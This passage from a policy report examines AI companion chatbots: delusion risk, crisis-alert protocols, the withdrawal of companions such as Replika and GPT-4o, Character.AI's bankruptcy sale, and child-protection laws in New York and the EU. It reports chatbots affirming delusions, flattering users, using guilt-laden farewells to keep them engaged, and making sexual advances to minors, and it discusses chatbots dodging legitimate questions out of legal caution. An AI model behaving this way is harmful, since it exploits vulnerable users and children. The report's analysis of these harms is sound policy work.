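Outside testers have been less positive. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, found in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a failure of the alerts to parents. An alert system that doesn't work can be worse than none if parents pay less attention because they trust it.

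### Can a chatbot cause delusions?

Some of the plaintiffs in California are living users who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. They state in their petition that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which clinicians have not established.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Since then, psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions developed during long conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them. In a 2025 case report, Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been going without sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

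Reports like this establish that chatbots sometimes affirm delusions, but not that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 25 people per 100,000 each year, so among a billion ChatGPT users, about 250,000 would develop one every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have talked to it while they were becoming ill. Mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so long nights with a chatbot can be a symptom of mania as well as a cause.

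In a more systematic search, Østergaard's team examined the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, most often in connection with delusions. Delusions linked to chatbot use are popularly called "AI psychosis", but this is not a diagnosis. The true number of cases could be higher because clinicians may not ask about chatbots, and the notes cannot establish whether chatbot use caused the harm.

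Sycophancy plausibly makes existing delusions worse, since agreement can strengthen a false belief and people who feel vindicated may avoid treatment. A provider doesn't need proof that chatbots cause psychosis to stop its own chatbot from agreeing with a user that her neighbours are spying on her. The change has little downside for other users. But it would be wrong to tell families that a chatbot made a relative psychotic when the evidence shows only that the psychosis came after the chatbot use.

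### How a crisis protocol works

A crisis protocol sets out what the provider does when a user appears to be in danger. Some US states now require companion providers to have one, as a later section explains. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional version for adults:

1. The user names another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of self-harm.
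3. If it detects one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
4. Trained staff review the situation, with the aim of doing so within an hour.
5. If they think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting a check-in. The message contains no details of the chat.

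Either the user or the trusted contact can end the arrangement at any time. ChatGPT may direct any user to a helpline or emergency services, whether or not they have a trusted contact, and OpenAI trains it to refuse to give instructions for self-harm. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, although it might refer threats against other people.

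Human review is necessary because software makes too many mistakes when the danger is rare. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide in a given week, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,485 people in danger and 9,985 who are not, so 87% of its alarms would be false. Across a billion users, staff would have to check more than eleven million people that week.

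A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. An optional system reduces reviewers' work because only enrolled users can trigger an alert to a contact, but the remaining reviews may still strain a small team. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they receive.

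### Should providers read private messages and alert someone?

The argument for alerts is that a referral relies on the user to seek help, and the user may be too ill to do so. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, more than 100 referrals were not enough. A parent or friend who is alerted can come round, stay the night and ring a doctor.

The argument against alerts is that people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her therapist, parents and best friend. An alert might have given them a chance to help. But her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2025 that Sophie may have held back from her therapist because talking to a chatbot had fewer consequences. If Sophie had known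 that ChatGPT could send alerts, she might not have told it either.

There is little direct evidence on whether alerts deter chatbot users, but research on therapy suggests that they might. In 2020, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber studied 66 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent had feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital. Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that US state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims of violence were associated with about 5% more homicides, perhaps because patients or therapists avoided the subject. Neither finding can be used to estimate the size of the effect for chatbots, because threats to others are different from suicidal thoughts and a message to a chosen friend is much less frightening than hospital. But both suggest that a protocol can deter some of the people it is meant to help.

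Reading users' conversations also intrudes on their privacy, even if no alert follows. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege outside companies review conversations without users' consent. The court has not ruled on that claim, but the claim shows why providers should not treat safety as a general permission to read conversations.

Monitoring can create legal risks for providers too. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that detects danger would find it harder to claim ignorance. If courts punish only companies that monitored users and failed to act, the safest legal strategy would be not to monitor. A duty to take reasonable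 steps to detect danger would remove that advantage, as long as it did not make companies liable for every death they failed to predict.

For adults, the best compromise is for the provider to detect a crisis automatically, offer immediate help in the conversation, and then alert only someone the user has chosen. This satisfies the proportionality test better than alerting relatives by default, because it keeps the user in control and avoids alerting an abusive partner. The provider should explain the arrangement at registration and offer it again later, since a person who is well can decide more calmly than one in crisis.

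The drawback is that isolated people may have nobody to name, and those most at risk may not enrol. A provider could offer to connect them directly to a trained crisis counsellor. Contacting emergency services against an adult's wishes is much harder to justify. It should require human review and strong evidence of immediate danger, because a false alarm can send police to the home of someone who was only describing a bad night.

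## What is owed to users when a companion is changed or shut down?

Providers sometimes cause distress by changing or withdrawing a companion that people rely on. Most providers' terms allow them to do this, and sometimes they should, because the companion is dangerous or they have run out of money. Users have a strong claim to a warning, time to leave and a copy of their conversations, but a much weaker claim to keep the companion itself.

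### Replika, GPT-4o and the Chinese apps

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without telling users in advance. Their companions remained available but deflected any intimate conversation, and some users felt that a stranger had replaced their partner. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March, Luka restored the feature, but only for people who had joined before February.

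*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Luka's removal of the feature to regulatory and safety pressure. Italy's data protection authority had just acted against Replika, partly because it had no age checks. Protecting children was a legitimate aim, but Luka could have pursued it with working age checks instead of removing the feature for every adult.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some had built their work around the model, and others regarded it as an irreplaceable companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers only, so free users who were attached to it had to pay to get it back. Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

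In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It pointed to new settings to make later models warmer and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that share could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

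Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that three Chinese apps, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced the suspension of their "AI agent" features. In Chinese apps, this term often covers custom chatbots with their own personas, so a user could lose a companion and still have the general assistant. The article gives no reason for the suspensions and does not describe the notice given to users, their reactions or any plans to restore the features. The timing suggests that the companies were preparing for China's new rules on companions. If so, users had fewer alternatives than Replika's users did, because rival apps were closing the same feature.

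### Grief and lasting harm

To compare such cases, Do and colleagues compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, from complete shutdowns to message limits. Companies made half of these changes for safety or to comply with laws or other outside rules such as app-store policies. In 20 cases they gave no adequate warning, and in 22 they offered no practical help, such as an export tool or temporary access to the old version.

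The team had enough data to analyse reactions to 19 of the events. They used software to check for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums about the affected platforms. For each event, they used a statistical model to estimate the trend over the previous 90 days and measure how far the next 14 days departed from it. They also used posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to help account for wider changes in mood.

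The table shows the immediate change in the odds that a post contained each sign. The last two columns show how much greater the change was when a company removed something that sustained the relationship, or offered no practical help. A dash means the analysis found no reliable difference.

| Sign of distress | Average event | Relationship interrupted | No practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
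| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |

These are relative changes. If 1% of posts had shown suicidal thoughts before an average event, about 1.1% would have afterwards. The estimates are also imprecise, and the plausible range for suicidal thoughts runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. The model showed no reliable sign that events affecting children or other vulnerable groups had worse effects, but there were few such events to study.

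Distressed posts may have increased because upset people posted more, rather than because individual users became more distressed. Software trained on mental health forums may also misread a sentence like "they killed her" when it refers to a chatbot. Except where users lost access altogether, the researchers included only events that had provoked documented complaints, so their sample leaves out changes that users accepted quietly.

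Grief alone doesn't show that the company wronged anyone. It also differs from lasting harm, such as a depression that continues for months, which a two-week window is too short to reveal. After the initial rise, stress declined by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, perhaps because users were recovering or because the most upset ones had left the forum.

Studies of single cases also lack long-term follow-up. Banks, whose research Do and colleagues describe, collected responses from 58 users around the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. De Freitas's team found that users mourned and had worse mental health after Replika's change. The evidence for acute distress is fairly good, but nobody knows how these users were a year later. Even short-lived distress is serious because a suicidal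 crisis can be brief and fatal, so a provider planning a withdrawal should have crisis support ready on the day.

### Selling Character.AI and its users' chats

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the consumer platform with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence that covers some of the technology but not users' chats.

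As of 5 December, the sale still needed the judge's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. If the sale goes through, adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner. Character.AI stresses in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will keep the service running and is not a data buyer. It also says that under-18 users' accounts and associated data will not transfer, but it doesn't promise to delete them.

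Keeping the chats with the platform makes sense for active users, who would otherwise lose their companion's history, but less sense for everyone else. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. But the service has only 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to a court filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Even if every active user were American and had one account, about nine million US accounts would be dormant, including some of the minors' accounts. The owners of dormant accounts gain nothing from the transfer unless they return.

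US bankruptcy law gives users some protection. If a company has promised not to pass on personal information, it can sell that information only if the sale keeps the promise or a judge approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. The judge must also consider whether the sale would break other laws. Character Technologies argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the chatbot, when asked, told users it would share nothing without their permission.

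A company shouldn't benefit from ambiguity in its own policy when its product gave users a clear assurance. There is some precedent for holding companies to what their chatbots tell people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about fares, although that decision doesn't bind American courts.

The judge ordered that an ombudsman be appointed after several states urged it, and the privacy expert Lucy Thompson took the role (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Protects Kids’ Privacy in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). She advises the court but cannot block the sale.

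Forty-two attorneys general have objected to Character.AI's sale of user chats. They argue that state law bars the company from selling chats that contain sensitive data or that users wrote as minors. The company's own exclusion is narrower, and appears not to cover a 19-year-old who confided in a character at 16. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the buyer's original $10 million offer did not require it to keep existing privacy protections or restrict what it did with the data. The buyer has since said it is committed to high privacy standards, but users could rely on that more safely if the judge wrote specific limits into the sale order.

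Those limits should require the buyer to keep the old privacy promises and forbid it to sell the chats separately. The company could also ask adults for permission before transferring their histories and delete dormant accounts whose owners don't reply, except where a court needs the records. That would make the platform less valuable to a buyer, and creditors would bear some of the loss, but users never agreed to let their private conversations serve as collateral for the company's debts.

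A sale doesn't guarantee that companions will stay the same either. The new owner will take over a business with heavy losses, so it has reason to raise prices, show more adverts or switch to a cheaper model. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that the new owner could also reverse safeguards for minors that Character.AI adopted voluntarily.

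### Notice and a transition period

Notice is easy to provide and gives people time to say goodbye, save their conversations or arrange other support. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. In the Reddit data, events without adequate notice had no worse immediate effects than those with it, but posts showing signs of depression increased more over the following days. The experiment is better evidence about cause, and the Reddit comparison is crude because it counts Soulmate's single week of notice as adequate.

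European consumers have a limited legal right to notice. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content, a company that makes an ongoing service significantly worse must tell customers reasonably far in advance. They can then cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. It could apply to a change like Replika's, but it does not address company closures.

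A month's notice is a reasonable minimum when a company changes or shuts down a companion for commercial reasons. Users got two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, which is little time for someone who has confided in the same model for two years and has no therapist. The warning, like a request for consent, should come from the company outside the conversation, because a company could use a character's farewell to sell a final month's subscription.

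When a safety change is urgent, the provider should make it at once and explain it the same day. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Waiting a month would have left users exposed to advice that the company knew was bad. The provider should also limit the change to the dangerous behaviour where it can, so that people do not lose a whole companion because of one fault.

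A bankrupt company may have no money for a transition. Character.AI's losses would consume the buyer's $24.7 million in cash in about three months. Regulators could require larger providers to set aside enough money for a short, orderly closure, much as some countries require travel companies to protect customers' holidays. A more realistic requirement for a small start-up would be to keep an export tool ready.

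### Taking the companion elsewhere

A useful export would include the chats, the saved memories and any persona instructions the user wrote. For a widower who has spent a year telling a companion about his wife, the chats may matter more than the companion, because they contain his recollections of her. Inflection let users of its Pi chatbot export their conversations when the company turned to business customers, and China's new rules let users copy their chat histories.

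The EU's GDPR gives users a right to data portability, which lets them take only the data they provided, in a format that another service can read. According to regulators' guidance, this right does not extend to what the company inferred. It may therefore exclude a saved note such as "he is loneliest on Sundays", although the user can request a copy under the separate right of access. Providers should include such notes in the export anyway, since a companion uses them to keep track of the relationship.

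Some users already keep these files themselves. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions on general-purpose models, using their own memory files, scheduled wake-ups or other tools. Six had no programming experience before they started. People who aren't engineers can therefore move a companion, but these users were unusually committed, and most people would need a simple import button.

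An export cannot fully reproduce a companion, because the model also shapes how the character talks. When Character.AI introduced a new model, some users complained that their characters no longer behaved consistently. Providers may also be unable to hand over a persona based on someone else's copyrighted work. Users can take the history and a description of the character, from which another model will produce something similar but not identical.

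The provider should let users download their data, check that the file opens, and then delete the company's copy. Users who don't want a copy should be able to skip the download, since an abusive partner could find a complete record on a shared computer. If users do nothing, the provider should delete their data after a final deadline rather than let it pass to whoever buys the servers.

### Is there a right to keep the companion?

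The case for continued access is that companies invite people to form these bonds and then keep all the power to end them. Do and colleagues call this "relational precarity". Their results suggest that changes do more harm when they interrupt the relationship, so it makes sense to preserve it where possible. But a right to keep a particular model indefinitely would be hard to justify.

One reason is cost. A provider has to reserve expensive chips for an old model, and as people leave, those chips are used less efficiently, so each remaining user costs more to serve. The provider must also keep testing the model and repairing its safeguards. Charging for access to the old model can cover some of this, but the price should be based on the cost of running it, not on how much an attached person would pay.

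Safety is a stronger objection to preserving access. Users valued GPT-4o's warmth, but its sycophancy could harm both them and the people they asked it about, so a user's consent alone does not justify keeping it available. Releasing the model publicly would preserve access without requiring the company to run it. The company that made Moxie, a children's robot, did something similar for the robot's basic functions when the company closed. But releasing a powerful chatbot would also let anyone remove its safeguards, and the company could not undo the release.

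Some people worry that guaranteed continuity would deepen dependence, because users would have less reason to build other relationships. Kirk's trial shows that separation distress can grow within a month. But nobody has compared users who were promised a permanent companion with users who were not, and fear of losing a companion might make some users more dependent on it. The worry is a reason not to promise permanence, but it does not justify sudden removal, which hurts dependent users and gives them no time to find an alternative.

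What a provider owes should also depend on what it sold. A company that advertises a companion who will "always be there", or sells a lifetime subscription, should refund customers if it withdraws the product early. It should also stop making such promises unless it has the money to keep them.

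## What do children's rights require of chatbots?

Children have the same rights as adults when they talk to a chatbot, plus some that exist because they are young. These rights require providers to remove features that exploit a child's attachment while keeping information and support available. New York has passed a law on such features, and the European Commission has proposed one. Both do more to prevent harmful attachment than to preserve what children gain from chatbots.

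### Rights that pull in different directions

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) protects people under 18. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified it, so it binds every EU country but not US states such as New York.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy tells an AI companion that he thinks he is gay, that his parents must not find out, and that he sometimes wishes he were dead. The Convention protects his life (Article 6) and requires states to protect him from abuse and exploitation (Article 19), which is a reason to make the provider respond to the danger. But he also has a right to privacy (Article 16), including some privacy from his parents. His right to information (Articles 13 and 17) matters more if he can't ask about sexuality at home.

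He also has a right to express his views on decisions that affect him, and adults must give those views weight according to his age and maturity (Article 12). His parents may guide him, but in a way that respects his "evolving capacities", meaning his growing ability to exercise his rights himself (Article 5). A parent has a good case for reading a seven-year-old's chats and a much weaker one for reading his. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, but that doesn't resolve the conflict, because telling his parents might save his life or might get him thrown out of the house.

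The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that interprets the Convention, applied it to digital services in *General Comment 25* (2021). It wants states to stop companies from using automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. Read literally, that would stop a chatbot from encouraging a nervous child before an exam, so it makes more sense as a rule against exploitative influence. The Committee also calls for a ban on profiling children for commercial purposes, and says children should not need parental consent to use preventive or counselling services online. That exemption would cover a child who messages a helpline, but probably not one who uses a companion app, which has no counsellor's training or duties.

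UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published the third edition of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. The guidance sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, data protection and support for children's development and wellbeing. It is not binding, and it leaves designers to decide what to do when safety and privacy conflict.

The boy's rights are easiest to reconcile if the chatbot answers his questions about sexuality, offers crisis help at once and keeps what he said about being gay out of any alert. If the danger is serious enough to involve an adult, the alert needs to say only that he may be at risk. He should also be able to choose in advance an adult other than his parents to receive it.

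### How chatbots affect minors

Minors may be more susceptible to a chatbot's influence than the adults in the trials described earlier. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) explains that sensitivity to rewards and social feedback develops before the brain systems that support impulse control and planning. Teenagers also learn from disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, which show them that they have misjudged something. A companion that always approves gives them fewer chances to learn this way. Neugnot-Cerioli bases her argument on developmental research and consultations with experts and AI companies, and she acknowledges that research on the effects of chatbots themselves is still limited.

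In a UK survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among those with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most such services exclude children under 13. Of the generative AI users in this age group, 14% confided in it. But if all ages were equally represented, only about 280 respondents were 11 or 12, so the 14% represents at most about 40 children.

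In the same survey, 59% of companion users said they spent more time on companions than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers surveyed. Galissaire cautions that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out companions, and that regretting time spent is not the same as addiction.

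Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines in more detail how overreliance develops, using posts from 260 Reddit communities. The researchers started with 895,600 posts, used keywords to find likely accounts of attachment or overuse, and had an AI model pick out those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. This left 3,930 posts containing 17,053 usable quotations, which they sorted into 53 topics with software and their own reading.

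Some users described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. Others turned to a chatbot when getting help elsewhere would have meant waiting for an appointment or a parent's permission.

The harms often came from the same qualities. A user who knew the chatbot wasn't real still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school. Another had a panic attack when the site went down, and a third gave up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. Some chatbots kept making sexual advances after users said they were underage or told them to stop. One turned sexual even though the user had set it up as a parent figure.

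These accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. People who post about chatbots on Reddit are not typical teenagers, and the keyword search over-represented posts that combined attachment with distress. Nobody verified the posters' ages. In a test, about 95% of the posts the AI model labelled as teenage were correctly labelled, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. All the accounts are also self-reported, so a teenager may blame a chatbot for failing grades that had another cause.

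Companies have much better evidence than Reddit can provide. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions for harm to minors, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The companies included Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

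### Designing for support without pressure

Namvarpour and colleagues apply four design principles, known as CARE, to companions:

- **Comprehensive needs:** adapt to what each user needs, which may be information or practical help instead of comfort.
- **Attachment-awareness:** don't use memory, attention or apparent feelings to make the user dependent.
- **Respectful empathy:** be warm but honest about being a machine, and respect the user's boundaries and identity.
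- **Ease of exit:** let users pause, delete memories or leave without guilt.

They propose enforcing these principles with software around the model that would control what it can remember and check its replies before the user sees them. For example, the software could block a sexual reply to a minor even if a role-play had gradually led the model to write one. Nobody has yet tested whether the whole system works, and the researchers warn that greater control over a companion might deepen some users' attachment.

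The principles fit the Convention well because they protect children without requiring them to stop talking to the chatbot. They are less useful for enforcement, because a company and a regulator could both support "respectful empathy" and still disagree about whether a given reply shows it. Lawmakers have therefore tried to be more specific.

### New York's twelve restricted features

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), known by its bill number, S9051B, sets out twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot has one of these features if, when talking to a minor, it does any of the following:

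1. suggests that it is human, alive or has human emotions
2. claims or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
3. presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
4. flatters the user or is sycophantic
5. raises the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response
6. uses health or personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
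7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has specified in regulations
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help or suitable adults
11. puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
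12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The law covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes general-purpose assistants, which is sensible because many people use them for emotional support. The law exempts workplace systems, as well as customer service, research and technical tools that cannot respond on other subjects.

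The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Families can complain to the attorney general, but the law gives them no express right to sue, so their remedy depends on the attorney general taking up the case.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

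The list would prohibit the pleading farewells that De Freitas's team found, at least when the user is a minor. It might not prohibit the most effective tactic in their experiments, hinting that the companion has one more thing to say, because a hint may not count as an "emotional appeal". The attorney general could add that tactic to the list through regulations.

### The EU proposal on emotional dependence

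Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed rules for AI companions in the EU KIDS Act, which would also cover social media and games. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, so none of the Act's duties apply yet.

Article 14 covers both companions and general-purpose chatbots that minors can access. Roeingh explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026) that providers would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games would not be allowed to switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use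 it.

The proposal does not forbid emotional conversation, so a chatbot could still comfort a lonely teenager. But "likely" is hard to apply with the current evidence. Kirk's trial shows that warmth can increase attachment in adults within a month, but no trial has followed children long enough to see who becomes dependent. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that the monitoring duty would exempt micro and small enterprises. That exemption is hard to defend, because the harm may take months to appear and a small company's users can be very attached.

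The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports placing companions and general chatbots under the same rules, but asks for clearer definitions and independent verification. Independent verification would be especially useful because each company would otherwise judge whether its own product was likely to make children dependent.

The proposal is less strict about access to chatbots than to social media. According to Galissaire, children under 13 generally could not have accounts on the social media and video platforms it covers, and those aged 13 and 14 would need supervised accounts. Children under 13 could still use chatbots if their parents enabled and controlled access. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* reports that a parliamentary committee had wanted a minimum age of 16 for AI companions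 unless parents agreed.

Parental control suits young children better than a 15-year-old who needs to discuss something privately. Even for young children, it relies on parents who may not know how their children use AI. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their child did. Just 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use.

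### Why memory is difficult to regulate

Both measures restrict memory because a companion that recalls yesterday's argument can seem to know the child. It can also build up a sensitive record. Privacy is the stronger reason for a limit, since memory made little difference to adults' attachment in Kirk's four-week trial.

Memory can also reveal a continuing crisis. Suppose the day after the 15-year-old said he sometimes wished he were dead, he mentions that he has given his guitar to a friend. Given what he said the night before, this could be a warning sign, even though it would sound generous on its own.

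The EU proposal would generally bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, but Roeingh notes an exception where using it is necessary for safety. New York's restriction on memory has no such exception. If the boy started a new session, even within twelve hours, the chatbot could not use his earlier disclosure. The provider could still store the disclosure. The restriction might not cover a separate system that alerts an adult, but the wording is unclear.

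The same problem arises with everyday risks. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. A child tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the allergy information to warn her.

New York could fix this by allowing a small safety record, separate from the companion's ordinary memory. It might contain a recent suicide warning or an allergy, but not the boy's sexuality or the name of his crush. The provider could use the record only to prevent harm, and a crisis warning would expire after a set time. The EU's exception needs similar limits, or companies could keep almost everything by claiming it might one day matter for safety.

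### Connecticut's test of foreseeable capability

Connecticut's rule for minors depends on what a companion is foreseeably capable of doing, so a regulator can assess risks before a child has had a harmful conversation. The three approaches therefore require different evidence.

| Measure | Main question | Most useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's S9051B | Does the chatbot have a restricted feature? | Conversations and memory settings | Separating kindness from flattery |
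| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Is the design likely to create emotional dependence? | Studies of children over months | Few such studies exist |
| Connecticut's rule | Is the companion foreseeably capable of the harm? | Tests before release and past incidents | Almost any model can fail under some prompt |

A companion might start a sexual role-play with a child only after thirty messages. New York could act on the transcript, while the main question under Connecticut's test would be whether the provider should have foreseen it. Users and researchers have already reported that long role-plays can turn sexual, so a provider that tested only single questions would have a poor excuse for missing it. The EU's test of emotional dependence fits this case less well, because a single sexual conversation can harm a child without making the child dependent.

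Courts could interpret "capable" too broadly. A language model can produce almost anything if someone tries hard enough, so an absolute test would bar minors from every chatbot. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill with similar wording because he feared it could lead to a total ban for minors. "Foreseeably" should limit the test to failures that competent testing or known incidents would reveal.

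### Would restrictions cost children useful support?

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, opposes banning chatbots for minors. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), she argues that lawmakers are copying social media rules that cut children off from benefits without addressing the risks. She accepts that suicides and other tragedies show a need for regulation, and favours parental controls, targeted safeguards and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

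Her case against bans is strong. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. That protected some teenagers from sexual role-play and pressure to keep chatting, but it took the service away from those who used it to cope or to practise difficult conversations. Some of the Reddit users preferred sensible limits and a block on sexual material to losing access altogether. Under Article 12, lawmakers should hear from such users before deciding what is good for them.

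The argument has less force against New York's law, which restricts features and leaves chatbots available. An assistant can tutor a student without claiming to love them. But the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring and accessibility tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, reports an industry warning that teenagers could lose access to tutoring. The law doesn't require that, but a company facing $25,000 per violation may exclude young users to avoid the risk.

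Vague wording makes such caution more likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa reports that Gluck's organisation gives the example of a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or illegal flattery. The ban on opinions creates a similar problem. If the boy asks whether something is wrong with him, a provider worried about the law might have its chatbot avoid the question when he most needs to hear that nothing is wrong.

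Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a precise list of forbidden sentences would be easy to get round. The attorney general could reduce it by publishing examples and treating a pattern of pressure more seriously than a single kind remark. The law also leaves unclear whether one unexpected reply is a violation. California's newer law avoids part of this problem by generally requiring "reasonable measures", along with risk assessments and independent audits. That gives careful companies a clearer defence, though a product that passed its audit could still hurt a child.

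### Can a service check ages without identifying everyone?

Any special rule for minors requires some way to tell who is a minor. Italy's data protection authority found that Replika had no age checks in early 2023, even though its developer said it excluded minors. Minors can easily lie when asked for their date of birth. Stricter forms of age assurance can estimate a user's age from their face or behaviour, or verify it with an identity document.

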